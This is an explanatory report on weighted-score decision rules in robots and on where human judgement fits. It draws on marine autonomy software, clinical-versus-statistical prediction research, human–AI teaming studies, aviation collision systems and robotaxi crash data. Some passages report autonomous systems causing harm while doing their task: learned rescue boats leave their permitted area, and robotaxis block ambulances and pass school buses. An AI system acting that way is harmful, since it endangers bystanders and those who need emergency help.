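# Weighted scoring and human judgement in safety-critical robot decisions

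## What a weighted score is and how a robot acts on it

A weighted score is a rule for choosing between actions that have different strengths. The robot rates each available action on several criteria, such as risk to people, delay or energy use. It multiplies each rating by a weight, which sets how much of one criterion is worth a given amount of another. Then it adds up the results and takes the action with the best total. Purchasing departments compare bids in much the same way, but a committee looks at the totals before signing a contract, while a robot usually acts on them immediately.

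Designers of autonomous systems often combine safety, legality, efficiency and passenger comfort into a single number, according to the computer scientist Tichakorn Wongpiromsarn in Iowa State University's *For autonomous robots, not all rules are equal*. Wongpiromsarn says this works well much of the time, but would make safety a limit rather than a weight.

### The decision cycle

The robot starts from a set of candidate actions. These may be a handful of named manoeuvres or thousands of combinations of speed and direction. For each candidate it predicts what would follow over the next few seconds: where it would be, where the people nearby would probably be, how late it would run. It turns those predictions into marks, one for each criterion, usually on a common scale such as 0 to 1, so that metres of clearance and seconds of delay can go into the same sum. The sum itself is short:

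S(a) = Σᵢ wᵢ × cᵢ(a)

Here a is an action, cᵢ(a) is its mark on criterion i, and wᵢ is the weight of that criterion. The robot begins the action with the largest S(a), and a fraction of a second later it senses its surroundings again and repeats the procedure.

Many engineers write the formula as a "cost", which counts bad things, and look for the smallest total, while others write it as a "reward" and look for the largest. The two are equivalent because whatever makes S largest makes −S smallest. The absolute size of the weights does not matter, because doubling all of them doubles every total without changing the order. Designers therefore often choose weights that add up to 1.

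Calculating a weighted score is easier than listing the candidate actions and predicting their outcomes. The robot cannot choose an action missing from the list, however good it would have been, and changing the weights cannot correct an inaccurate mark caused by a bad prediction.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a hospital robot carrying blood to a ward meets a patient with a walking frame in a corridor. It chooses among three actions by scoring each on safety, with a weight of 0.7, and punctuality, with a weight of 0.3.

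| Action | Safety mark | Punctuality mark | Safety × 0.7 | Punctuality × 0.3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass at full speed | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.79 |
| Pass slowly | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.18 | **0.81** |
| Stop and wait | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.03 | 0.73 |

The robot passes slowly. Compared with full speed, slowing down gains 0.20 on safety, which is worth 0.14 after weighting, and loses 0.40 on punctuality, which is worth 0.12. Stopping would gain another 0.10 on safety, worth 0.07, and lose another 0.50 on punctuality, worth 0.15. The robot does not stop because, under these weights, the extra safety is worth less than the lost punctuality. A safety mark of 0.90 means a 90 per cent chance that nobody gets hurt only if the designer built the scale that way.

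All three actions are Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other action beats them on one criterion without being worse on another. Passing slowly but close to the patient, with marks of 0.80 and 0.60, would not be Pareto-optimal, and it would score lower than passing slowly under any positive weights. The choice among Pareto-optimal actions depends on the weights. This robot would go by at full speed with a safety weight below about 0.67 and would stop with one above about 0.83.

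A person with enough time could look over the three options and discover which they prefer. Benjamin (2026) explains in *Multi-Objective Optimization in the IvP Helm*, a lecture for engineering students at MIT, that a robot at work decides several times a second without human involvement, so somebody has to give it the relative importance of its goals beforehand.

### A fielded case: the IvP Helm

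The lecture concerns the IvP Helm, a program that steers uncrewed boats and underwater vehicles. (IvP stands for interval programming, its method of finding the best total.) It belongs to an open-source package, MOOS-IvP, which according to MIT has run on dozens of types of vehicle since its release in 2006. *Nested Autonomy for Unmanned Marine Vehicles with MOOS-IvP* (Benjamin, Schmidt and colleagues, 2010) reports several hundred hours of trials in the water, on underwater vehicles, autonomous kayaks and two larger surface craft from a NATO research centre. These figures show that the method runs reliably enough for people to keep using it, but they do not measure how often it chose well.

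The helm divides its work among modules called behaviours. One steers toward the next waypoint, another avoids an obstacle, and another keeps the vehicle inside its permitted area. On each cycle, the helm reads the latest messages from the sensors and the operator, determines which behaviours should be active, and collects a function from each that assigns a value to every possible combination of heading and speed. It then finds the combination with the largest weighted sum and publishes it. A separate computer on the vehicle turns that heading and speed into rudder and thrust.

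In the student exercise in *Introduction to Helm Autonomy* (Benjamin, 2026), the helm chooses among 360 headings and 41 speeds, or 14,760 combinations, four times a second. An underwater vehicle also has to choose a depth, and one configuration in the optimisation lecture has 3.7 million combinations. Checking them all would take too long, so the helm approximates each behaviour's function with flat or sloping pieces, whose simple shapes let it find the best total without trying every option. Benjamin says the answer is guaranteed to be the true optimum. This is correct for the sum as given, but the functions or weights may still be poorly chosen.

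Because a helm behaviour rates every heading, its function can show that passing an obstacle on the left and passing it on the right are equally good, and the sum can then favour whichever side also leads to the waypoint. Benjamin's *Introduction to Marine Autonomy* (2026) describes older alternatives. Under winner-take-all, the most important behaviour has complete control, even when a small change of course would have satisfied every behaviour. Under vector averaging, each behaviour contributes one preferred direction and the robot takes the weighted mean. Benjamin compares this to two friends at a cinema who want to see the second and sixth films on the list, so they go to the fourth, which neither of them wanted.

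The weights need not stay constant. *The AvoidObstacleV24 Behavior* (Benjamin, 2024) documents an obstacle-avoidance module that scores each manoeuvre by how close it would bring the vehicle to the obstacle. In the example settings, anything within 8 metres gets the lowest score and anything beyond 16 metres the highest. The module's weight depends on the current distance to the obstacle. It is zero at 50 metres and rises linearly to its maximum of 300 at 10 metres, so it is 150 at 30 metres. In one of Benjamin's lecture examples, a behaviour for circling an area has a fixed weight of 100. If the two ran together, obstacle avoidance would have the greater weight once the obstacle was within about 37 metres. The person who entered 50, 10 and 300 in the configuration file set that distance, perhaps without calculating it.

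Before a robot weighs its options, a kind of decision tree usually switches behaviours on and off according to the state of the mission, as *Census-Based Population Autonomy For Distributed Robotic Teaming* (2025) describes. A behaviour that is off contributes nothing to the sum, as if its weight were zero, so a mistake in the tree can remove a safety criterion entirely even when its configured weight is high. *Evaluating Collaborative Autonomy in Opposed Environments using Maritime Capture-the-Flag Competitions* (Beason, Novitzky and colleagues, 2024) reports on a contest for robot boats whose organisers prevented this by requiring every entry to keep two behaviours running at all times, one for avoiding collisions and one for staying inside the playing area.

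### Where learned planners come in

Engineers wrote every function in the helm by hand, but machine learning is now taking over some of that work, and a learned behaviour can supply one of the functions in the sum. Gonzalez, Paine and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Compliance-Integrated Coevolution*, gave robot boats the task of rescuing swimmers. Each boat's rescue behaviour was a small neural network. An evolutionary algorithm bred these networks over 30,000 simulated missions, keeping those whose teams reached the most swimmers and those that added most to their team's total. The network outputs one heading and one speed. The software converts these into a preference function that peaks at that heading and speed, then adds it, with a weight, to two hand-written functions, one for the right-of-way rules at sea and one for staying in the operating area. A separate safety filter overrides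 the resulting command when a collision looks imminent.

On a river, with eight boats and forty simulated swimmers, the learned behaviour did about as well as a hand-designed one. It reached 36 to 38 swimmers in five minutes, against 36 to 40, and no boats collided. But in each of the three trials, three or four of the eight boats left the operating area, compared with two under the hand-designed behaviour. The pull towards the swimmers had outweighed the function for staying in the area, and Gonzalez and colleagues suggest giving that function a larger weight. Under the filter, a safe position was at least 13 metres from every other boat, yet each trial of the learned behaviour produced three to five encounters at less than 8 metres. River currents, which the boats' control model left out, may explain some of these. Three trials are too few for fine comparisons, but they do show that a learned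 function can outweigh a hand-written one when the two are added together.

People could still adjust the weights. In a separate simulation, four rescue boats worked among eight others that got in their way. The researchers shifted weight from the learned behaviour to the right-of-way rules in steps of 10 per cent, without retraining. Across the resulting range of outcomes, saving more swimmers came with more near-misses. They suggest that a team running out of time might change its own weights during a mission and accept a higher risk of collision.

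A learned network can also replace the sum altogether, turning sensor readings directly into a command. The trade-off is then made during training, where a reward function, often itself a weighted sum, determines what behaviour the network learns. Gonzalez and colleagues describe earlier learned controllers for boats as heavily dependent on carefully tuned rewards and hard to adapt without retraining. An operator who finds that such a boat takes too many risks has no single number to adjust in the field.

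### Four places for human judgement

People can apply their judgement to a scoring robot when they design the score, when they approve an action, when they supervise the robot and can stop it, and when they review its actions afterwards.

Design is the first stage and has the widest effect. *The Safety of Autonomy* (2024) observes that people given a loosely defined goal, such as driving from York to London, fill in the details themselves, whereas developers of autonomous systems leave those details to a machine. A hospital porter who meets a patient with a walking frame can look at the patient's face before deciding what to do, but the robot's designer has to decide months earlier for all such patients and record the decision as the weights 0.7 and 0.3.

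A person cannot approve most of a robot's actions one by one, because a robot that chooses four times a second makes 14,400 choices an hour. A person can approve a plan, or an exceptional step for which the robot stops and asks, but even that requires a working connection. In the ocean-monitoring networks that Benjamin and colleagues considered, information took 10 to 30 minutes to travel between the vehicles and the operators, and they judged that an operator could adjust the network at most once an hour.

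A supervisor with the power to stop the robot has less to do, because they can leave it alone until something looks wrong. An operator of the IvP Helm can use a manual override to switch it from its DRIVE state to PARK. But a supervisor may not be able to use such a control in time. According to University of York's *Human control of AI and autonomy* (2019), by the safety engineer John McDermid, a supervisor needs enough time to understand what the system is about to do, enough knowledge to judge it, and the skill to carry out the alternative, which fades without practice. McDermid adds that the knowledge should come from outside the system, because a supervisor who has only the system's own information may end up clicking "OK" to everything. Where people cannot meet these conditions, the only human control left is the decision whether to deploy the robot at all, which then has to rest on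 confidence that the robot can bring itself to a safe state. A car may need a few tens of seconds to pull over, and a ship may need several days to reach port. The hospital robot can stop where it stands, but whoever is waiting for the blood then has to wait longer.

Reviewing a decision after someone is hurt cannot help that person, but it can correct the score for later decisions. Wongpiromsarn complains that combining everything into one number makes it difficult to see why the robot chose as it did. This is a fair criticism of robots that store only their totals. From a log of every mark and weight, an investigator could see that passing slowly beat full speed by 0.02 and which products made the difference, but could not tell whether 0.7 was the right weight.

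Anyone who has to approve such a robot therefore faces three questions: how far to trust the score, who sets the weights, and what people do when the score is wrong. If the patient in the corridor stumbles as the robot passes, the hospital will have to explain why it relied on a total of 0.81 instead of a porter's judgement, and who chose the 0.7 and with what authority over patients who never saw it. It will also have to say what the nurse at the far end of the corridor could have done in the two seconds available.

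## Comparing the formula with the person it would replace

A hospital that has to explain why it relied on a weighted score of 0.81 instead of a porter's judgement can cite about a century of research, mostly in psychology, that favours formulas more strongly than most people expect. Nearly all of this research concerns forecasts, such as whether a prisoner will reoffend, but a robot in a corridor has to do more than forecast.

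### The record of simple formulas

In the 1920s the sociologist Ernest Burgess studied the records of 1,000 men who had come up for parole in Illinois. He noted 21 facts about each man, such as his age and his offence, and counted how many suggested he would succeed on parole. This is a weighted score in which every weight is 1. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) reports that only one of the 68 men with 16 or more favourable facts committed another crime, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five.

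Two prison psychiatrists also assessed the men. The psychologist Paul Meehl compared their results with Burgess's count in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the book that began the modern argument. Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* reproduces the passage. When the psychiatrists predicted success, they were right 85 and 80 per cent of the time, against 76 per cent for the count. When they predicted failure, they were right 30 and 51 per cent of the time, against 69 per cent for the count. They could also class a man as doubtful, whereas the count covered everyone. Recht gives different figures for the count, using a cut-off of ten favourable facts: 86 per cent for predicted successes and 51 per cent for predicted failures. The two accounts disagree about where the count did well, but the psychiatrists did not do better overall in either.

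Another study in Meehl's book gave the experts much more information than the formula used. A clerk at the University of Minnesota predicted the grades of 162 new students by putting two numbers, school rank and an aptitude score, into an equation. Five counsellors had the same two numbers, plus further tests, an interviewer's notes and a meeting with each student. The counsellors' predictions correlated with the actual grades at 0.35 for the men and 0.69 for the women, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation. The clerk's correlated at 0.45 and 0.70. The differences were too small to be statistically significant, so the interviews and extra tests gave the counsellors no measurable advantage.

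Meehl found between 16 and 20 such comparisons, depending on how strictly they were selected, and in all but one the formula did about as well as the expert or better. He thought it was too early to state a general law, because almost all of them concerned predictions of success in training, reoffending or recovery from psychosis. By 1996, when Grove and Meehl published *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, there were 136 studies. In *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000) calculated that formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate on average and did substantially better in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies, depending on the analysis. Meehl later estimated that the experts did better in no more than 5 per cent.

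In about half the studies, or somewhat more, the formula and the person were roughly tied. An insurer pricing thousands of policies can treat a tie as a reason to use the formula, because it is cheaper. A tie is a weaker reason to use the formula in a robot that can hurt people, because two methods with the same accuracy can make very different mistakes.

### Why adding up can beat judging

Robyn Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, showed that the formulas hardly needed the best weights to win. An "improper" model is a weighted sum whose weights are not fitted to data. Dawes and a colleague took five sets of judgements and, for each, drew 10,000 sets of weights at random, fixing only the direction in which each factor counted. They also tried giving every factor the same weight. The table shows how well each method's predictions correlated with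 the truth.

| What the judges had to predict | Judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Best possible weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether 861 patients were psychotic or neurotic | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Grades of 90 Illinois students, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| The same grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Later faculty ratings of Oregon students | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
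| Values that experimenters had assigned to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

In every row, random weights matched or beat the judges on average, and equal weights beat them. The judges in the first row were 29 clinical psychologists, and only five of them did better than equal weights.

Dawes's explanation is that experts are good at knowing what to look for but bad at combining what they find. In one study he cites, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded several features of each, and then rated the overall severity. Their ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the features the doctors had recorded did predict survival.

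A person also combines the same facts differently on different days. Researchers have tested this by fitting a weighted sum to an expert's past judgements and then using the sum in the expert's place. The sum usually predicts better than the expert because it applies the expert's own weights the same way every time. In one apparent exception, 43 bank loan officers identified future bankruptcies slightly better than the sums fitted to their judgements, 74 per cent against 72, but a reanalysis that rescaled the financial ratios reversed the result. Dawes adds that a single ratio, assets to liabilities, got 80 per cent right.

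This advantage largely carries over to robots. Given the same marks, the hospital robot will choose the same action at the end of a night shift as at the beginning, while few porters would be that consistent. But if the marks are wrong, it will repeat the same mistake just as reliably.

### The broken leg

Meehl also gave the best-known argument for the expert, which is that a person may know a relevant fact that the formula leaves out. In his example, Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90 per cent of Fridays, so a prediction based on his habits is that he will go this Friday. Someone who knows that he has just broken his leg will predict that he won't go.

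Meehl accepted that people notice such things, which formulas leave out. But he wanted somebody to keep count of how often clinicians are right when they insist that a case is different. If the table has a better record in those cases, one can ignore the clinician. People do tend to see too many exceptions. Dawes recalls a veterans' hospital that gave up a diagnostic formula because it made obvious errors, although as far as he knew nobody had ever found a clinician who did better.

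Recht explains why the formula is so hard to beat under Meehl's rules. Put everyone with the same recorded data x into one group, and let q be the share of that group for whom the event happens. If S(p, 1) is the score for predicting p when it happens and S(p, 0) the score when it does not, the average score in the group is

q × S(p, 1) + (1 − q) × S(p, 0)

The best prediction therefore depends only on q and the scoring function. A person who has the same data, must treat identical records alike and is judged by their average score can at best match a table that contains the correct value of q. The expert can do better only by knowing something that is not in x, such as the broken leg.

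In the corridor it might be a drip line trailing behind the patient, or a greyness in the face that a porter would recognise as the start of a faint. If the robot cannot detect these things, or none of its criteria depend on them, it will still score passing slowly at 0.81. Meehl's remedy of counting the exceptions would work for a porter who overrules the robot every day, but it would work badly for the exceptions that matter most, because a hospital might see only two or three of them a year.

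Mistakes also have different consequences. A wrong forecast about Professor Glotz leaves a cinema seat empty, while a robot's mistake can injure someone. An average reflects that severity only if the scoring function does. If the penalty for an injury is 1,000 times the penalty for a needless stop, the rule with the best average score stops the robot whenever the chance of injury exceeds 1 in 1,000. The comparisons in Dawes's table use correlations, which include no such penalties. Remus and Jenicke raised this objection in 1978. Dawes replied that most social choices only require ranking candidates, and that nobody had named a set of penalties under which the clinicians would do better than the formula. That was a reasonable answer for graduate admissions, but the penalties are easy to name for a robot working among patients.

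### What carries over to a robot

The hospital robot's score combines marks and weights. Each mark rests on a prediction, such as how close the robot will come to the walking frame, which can later be checked against what happened. The research on formulas applies directly to these predictions. The weight of 0.7 for safety is a value judgement, and no later event can show that it should have been 0.6. Dawes also recommended sums for aims that nobody can measure, such as a student's eventual professional fulfilment, but all the evidence in his table comes from measurable outcomes.

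His result about equal weights also depends on a condition that robot decisions usually don't meet. He says it generally holds as long as the factors are not negatively correlated. Good students tend to have both good grades and good test scores, so it makes little difference which counts for more. For a robot, safer options tend to be slower, so the relative weight of safety and speed can matter more.

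A short calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that one designer counts safety double and another counts speed double, and that the marks for both criteria have the same spread. If the correlation between the two criteria is r, the correlation between the designers' totals is

(4 + 5r) / (5 + 4r)

With unrelated criteria (r = 0) this gives 0.80, the figure Dawes quotes. With r = 0.5 it rises to 0.93, and the designers will rarely disagree about much. With r = −0.5 it falls to 0.50, and at r = −0.8 it reaches zero, so knowing one designer's totals doesn't help you predict the other's.

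The safety and punctuality marks for the three actions in the corridor have a correlation of about −0.97. If the designer replaced the weights of 0.7 and 0.3 with equal weights, passing at full speed would score highest, with 0.85 against 0.75 for passing slowly. Dawes would object that the designer must first standardise the marks, so that each criterion varies equally across the options. With standardised marks and equal weights, passing slowly scores highest. The robot's speed past the patient would therefore depend on a rescaling step that few people outside the design team would hear about.

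Some conflict of this kind is unavoidable, because among Pareto-optimal actions any gain in safety means losing some speed. Dawes describes a case where equal weights settled a dispute about physical harm. In 1974 the Denver police wanted a bullet more likely to stop an attacker from shooting back, and civil liberties groups feared worse injuries. Two researchers, Hammond and Adelman, asked the policymakers which qualities mattered and had ballistics experts rate the bullets on them. The policymakers could not agree on weights, so the researchers used equal ones, and the city council accepted the resulting bullet. It had more stopping power than the standard bullet and was less likely to cause injury, so it would have scored higher than the old one with any positive weights. But seven other bullets were also Pareto-optimal, and choosing among the eight required weights. The most useful step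 may have been asking the policymakers about values and the experts about bullets, instead of asking everyone about both.

Recht lists further conditions: few possible outcomes, machine-readable data, and a future that resembles the past. A robot's list of candidate actions meets the first well enough. The third is less certain, because statistical rules lose accuracy as the people they describe change. Recht notes that medical risk assessments may stay the same for decades even though they no longer work well after a few years. A robot tuned on an orthopaedic ward, where most patients walk slowly, could misjudge the children on another floor.

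A porter could not study the robot's options four times a second, whereas the Minnesota counsellors could read a file and meet the student before they answered. For the fastest decisions, the realistic alternatives to the score are a simpler automatic rule, such as always stopping when someone is near, or having no robot in the corridor.

### People and AI deciding together

One of the studies in Meehl's book gives reason to doubt an arrangement many deployers would like, in which a person checks the machine so that they need not choose between the two. Counsellors who saw the formula's prediction before making their own tended to do worse than the formula, though the result was only borderline significant. But the poorer counsellors improved when they could use the formula, and caught up with the better ones.

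More recent evidence follows the same pattern. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. Measured in Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two averages in standard deviations, the combination scored 0.64 higher than people alone but 0.23 lower than whichever was better alone (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

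For a deployer, the average is less useful than the results split by whether people or the AI did better alone. Where people were better, adding the AI improved on their performance by 0.46. Where the AI was better, adding people reduced its performance by 0.54. Two tasks from a single research project show the pattern. The AI was right 73 per cent of the time in both. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time and the combination 69 per cent. In identifying birds, people were right 81 per cent of the time and the combination 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust their own opinion. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference on average.

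In more than 95 per cent of these systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, which is also how many organisations expect human oversight of a robot to work. Part of the loss may come from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* (2026) gives the example of a Volvo experiment in which almost 30 per cent of people let a semi-autonomous car hit an object. But people also lose accuracy by overruling correct answers, as a supervisor does when stopping a robot too often.

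*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), from a Max Planck group, later argued that the average is too pessimistic and that results depend on whether people can learn from working with the AI. This is plausible for robots. When a robot stops on command, there is no record of what would have happened otherwise, and a supervisor who never finds out whether an intervention was necessary cannot learn when to intervene.

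Even with newer AI, combinations of people and AI are not clearly better than people alone. Brodeur and colleagues (2026) had teams try to reproduce published social science results. Teams of people assisted by AI did better than teams led by AI, but no better than people working without it. AI working alone reproduced 37 per cent of the results, and Brodeur and colleagues consider it useful where human review would be too expensive. The people were the stronger partner, which fits the earlier division fairly well, but adding AI did not produce the expected gain.

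For someone approving a robot, the main limitation of these averages is that many of the experiments measured performance only by overall accuracy. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that in high-stakes work it may be worth keeping a person who lowers accuracy slightly but prevents rare and very serious errors. They found only three experiments that assigned separate parts of a task to people and AI beforehand. These showed a gain of 0.22, but the estimate is so uncertain that the true effect could be a loss.

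### Two cases from the air

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were converging at the same height near Überlingen in southern Germany. Both carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that exchanges signals between aircraft so that it can tell one crew to climb and the other to descend. The air traffic controller in Zurich, who was working alone while part of his equipment was down for maintenance, noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev crew to descend. Seconds later, TCAS commanded the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Tupolev crew followed the controller, the Boeing crew followed TCAS, and both aircraft descended until they collided. All 71 people on board died.

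The controller did not know what TCAS had commanded. His instruction might have worked if the Boeing had stayed level, but the Boeing was already carrying out its half of a pair of manoeuvres that the two TCAS systems had coordinated. Überlingen shows the danger of unclear authority, and of letting a person overrule one machine when another is relying on it. International rules later made clear that pilots should follow a TCAS command over a controller's contrary instruction.

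The 2002 Überlingen collision is weak evidence about weighted scores, because the TCAS of the time worked from fixed rules about closing times and distances. Its successor, ACAS X, does choose commands by calculated cost. A single collision also cannot show how often controllers or machines are right, since accident reports don't cover the occasions when a controller's instruction worked.

Automatic ground-collision avoidance in fighter aircraft can override the pilot. The US Air Force began fitting the system to its F-16s in 2014. It continually predicts the path the aircraft would take if it rolled upright and pulled up hard, and compares that path with a stored map of the terrain. When the recovery would only just clear the ground, the system takes control, performs the manoeuvre and returns control to the pilot. In 2016 a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a hard turn, and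 the system pulled his F-16 out of a steep dive. The Air Force credits the system with saving at least ten pilots.

Each of these rescues is convincing by itself, because an unconscious pilot in a dive has no other way out. They support automatic action when the person cannot act at all, which is easier to justify than the claim that a machine outperforms an alert person. The system also avoids most of the trade-off that makes scoring hard, because it waits until an attentive pilot would already have pulled up and so rarely interferes with the mission. Its designers ranked doing no harm and not getting in the pilot's way above preventing crashes. In this report's terms, the system is a safety filter with a priority ranking behind it. The rescues are not evidence of how a system that added up scores for safety and mission success would have performed.

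### Robotaxis and the average driver

The largest body of field evidence comes from Waymo, the robotaxi company that began as Google's self-driving project. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same areas of four American cities from 2021 to 2024. The three researchers work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by car insurers.

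Robotaxi companies had to report even trivial scrapes, while people report far less. To make the comparison fair, the researchers read the crash descriptions and kept only those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police, about 22 per cent of 736 crashes on public roads with the automation engaged. Waymo's driverless cars accounted for 64 of these over about 50 million miles, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Smart Cities Dive reports that Waymo's rate was 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68 per cent lower than the human rate of 4.06.

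A gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. Given Waymo's 64 crashes, the expected number over the same distance might be anywhere from about 50 to 80, and even 80 would put Waymo some 60 per cent below the human rate. Sorting the crashes involved judgement, but people don't report about half of their crashes, which probably makes the human rate look lower than it is. Waymo's rate was 76 per cent lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 35 per cent lower in San Francisco, and 4 per cent higher in Austin, where it had driven relatively little.

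Severe harm needs to be counted separately. IIHS found 81 per cent fewer crashes with injuries, and Waymo's own figures show 5 injury crashes involving pedestrians, compared with 66 for its human benchmark. But there is only about one death for every 80 million miles driven on American roads, so human drivers would have caused or suffered fewer than one death over the distance IIHS studied. That distance is too short to show whether driverless cars prevent deaths.

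Crash counts also leave out some harms. A 2026 Streetsblog opinion piece cites robotaxis that block emergency crews or pass school buses, and notes that federal regulators had warned of a pattern of driverless vehicles interfering with first responders. A police officer waving traffic through a red light is a "broken-leg" case, in which a fact outside the usual rules changes the right action. A fleet with an excellent average record can still handle such cases worse than an ordinary driver would.

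The figures compare whole systems, so Waymo's result reflects its sensors, maps, software and choice of where to operate, and the study does not separate the method of choosing actions from the rest. Some of the gain comes from how badly some people drive, since IIHS mentions drivers who are drowsy, impaired or inattentive. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91 per cent less often than human drivers did, as one would expect from a machine that is never distracted by a phone. A hospital porter walking beside a patient may be much harder to outperform.

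### Setting up a fair comparison

A hospital would therefore have to compare its own robot with its own porters, starting by giving both the same decisions to make. Burgess's psychiatrists could skip the doubtful cases, and a robot that stops and asks for help whenever a corridor is crowded would have the same advantage. The hospital should choose the encounters in advance and count every request for help separately, as neither right nor wrong.

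It should then run the comparison twice. In the first run, porters see only what the robot's sensors recorded, which shows whether the score combines that information better than they do. In the second, they stand in the corridor and use everything they notice. If they do much better in the second run, the robot is missing facts that matter, and the remedy is a new sensor or criterion rather than different weights.

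The comparison also needs to give the porter the same amount of time as the robot. If the robot has two seconds before it reaches the patient, a porter who studies a recording for a minute has an easier task. The hospital can still collect slow judgements, which may be the best available standard for what the robot should have done, but they do not show what a porter would have done in its place.

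Severe errors should have a column of their own. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the hospital tries three arrangements in 10,000 encounters each.

| Arrangement | Needless delays | People knocked | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot alone | 196 | 4 | 200 |
| Porter alone | 498 | 2 | 500 |
| Robot with a porter who can stop it | 349 | 1 | 350 |

The robot makes the fewest total errors when it works alone, and involving the porter looks like the loss that Vaccaro and colleagues found on average. If knocking someone over is as bad as 100 needless delays, the totals become 596, 698 and 449, and the robot with a porter is best. The robot with a porter overtakes the robot alone at 51 delays per person knocked over. The number of delays counted per person is itself a weight, so a hospital that publishes only a combined total has used one weighted score to approve another.

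Keeping the columns separate also shows how little the trial has established about injuries. The difference between four people knocked and one could easily be chance. To find out whether the porter had prevented any injuries, the hospital would need far more encounters, most of them staged or simulated.

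## Choosing what the score counts

The hospital's trial counted needless delays and people knocked over because someone had decided those errors were worth counting. A designer makes a similar decision when choosing the criteria for a weighted score, and whatever the designer leaves out will not count in the robot's decisions. "Avoid harm" cannot be a criterion as it stands, because no sensor measures harm and people disagree about what it includes.

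### From "avoid harm" to a list of outcomes

*Multi-criteria analysis*, a 2009 British government manual, has the whole team start by asking what would distinguish a good choice from a bad one. For the hospital robot, a bad choice might mean that it hits the patient, that the patient steps back in alarm and falls without any contact, that the blood arrives late, or that the robot blocks a resuscitation team. Each of these outcomes adds to the people affected, who include the patient with the walking frame, visitors, nurses and whoever needs the blood. For driverless cars, *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) lists passengers, cyclists, nearby residents, regulators and the public body that maintains the roads, among others.

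In the corridor example, stopping earned a perfect safety mark, so designers can easily miss the blocked resuscitation team. Legal Reader reports that a Waymo car blocked an ambulance heading to a mass shooting in Austin in March 2026. That car would also lose no points under a safety criterion that counted only collisions.

The list should contain outcomes rather than ways of achieving them. Knox and colleagues give the example of a seemingly prudent penalty for changing lanes, which discourages a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. The British Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024) recommends asking "why" repeatedly until the answer is something people want for its own sake. "Stay a metre from people" fails this test because the hospital wants that distance in order to prevent injuries and alarm. A robot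 could stay a metre from one patient by reversing into another.

### Scales, ranges and the size of a harm

Each outcome then needs a scale. Some outcomes have a natural scale, such as minutes of delay, but others need a constructed one, such as four described levels of alarm, from "does not react" to "loses balance". Equal steps on a natural scale may not be equally important. The manual suggests giving good marks for delivery on time, lower marks for slight lateness and zero for anything very late. This would suit blood deliveries better than a score that falls by the same amount for each minute of delay.

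Injuries also differ in probability and severity. One common way to combine them is to list the possible injuries k, estimate the probability pₖ(a) of each under action a, multiply it by a number sₖ for its severity, and add up the results:

H(a) = Σₖ pₖ(a) × sₖ

Suppose passing the patient at full speed carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a bruise, with severity 1, and a 1 in 100,000 chance of a fracture, with severity 200. The expected harm H is 0.001 + 0.002 = 0.003. If passing slowly halves the chance of a bruise and quarters the chance of a fracture, H falls to 0.001. The severity numbers, like weights, are value judgements. They cannot come straight from a medical ranking like the Abbreviated Injury Scale, which grades injuries from 1 to 6, because a grade 4 injury is not simply twice as bad as a grade 2.

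To turn H into a mark, the designer has to choose a range. If an H of 0 earns a mark of 1 and an H of 0.01 earns a mark of 0, the options get the safety marks used in the corridor example: 0.70 for passing at full speed, 0.90 for passing slowly and 1.00 for stopping, which has no expected harm. As a precaution, a designer might extend the range to 0.02 to cover worse accidents. The marks then become 0.85, 0.95 and 1.00. The robot now passes at full speed, even though the safety weight is still 0.7, because each unit of harm lowers the mark by half as much as before.

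The Government Analysis Function distinguishes a global scale, whose limits do not depend on the options, from a local scale, whose limits are the best and worst options available. A local scale is convenient for a committee with a fixed shortlist but hazardous for a robot that draws up a new list four times a second, because its weights change meaning with every list. The table shows the corridor totals under four choices of range, all with weights of 0.7 and 0.3. The last column also includes the option of squeezing past at full speed, which has a safety mark of 0.10 on the original scale.

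| Action | Global, harm 0 to 0.01 | Global, harm 0 to 0.02 | Local, three actions | Local, four actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass at full speed | 0.79 | **0.90** | 0.30 | 0.77 |
| Pass slowly | **0.81** | 0.85 | 0.63 | **0.79** |
| Stop and wait | 0.73 | 0.73 | **0.70** | 0.70 |
| Squeeze past at full speed | – | – | – | 0.30 |

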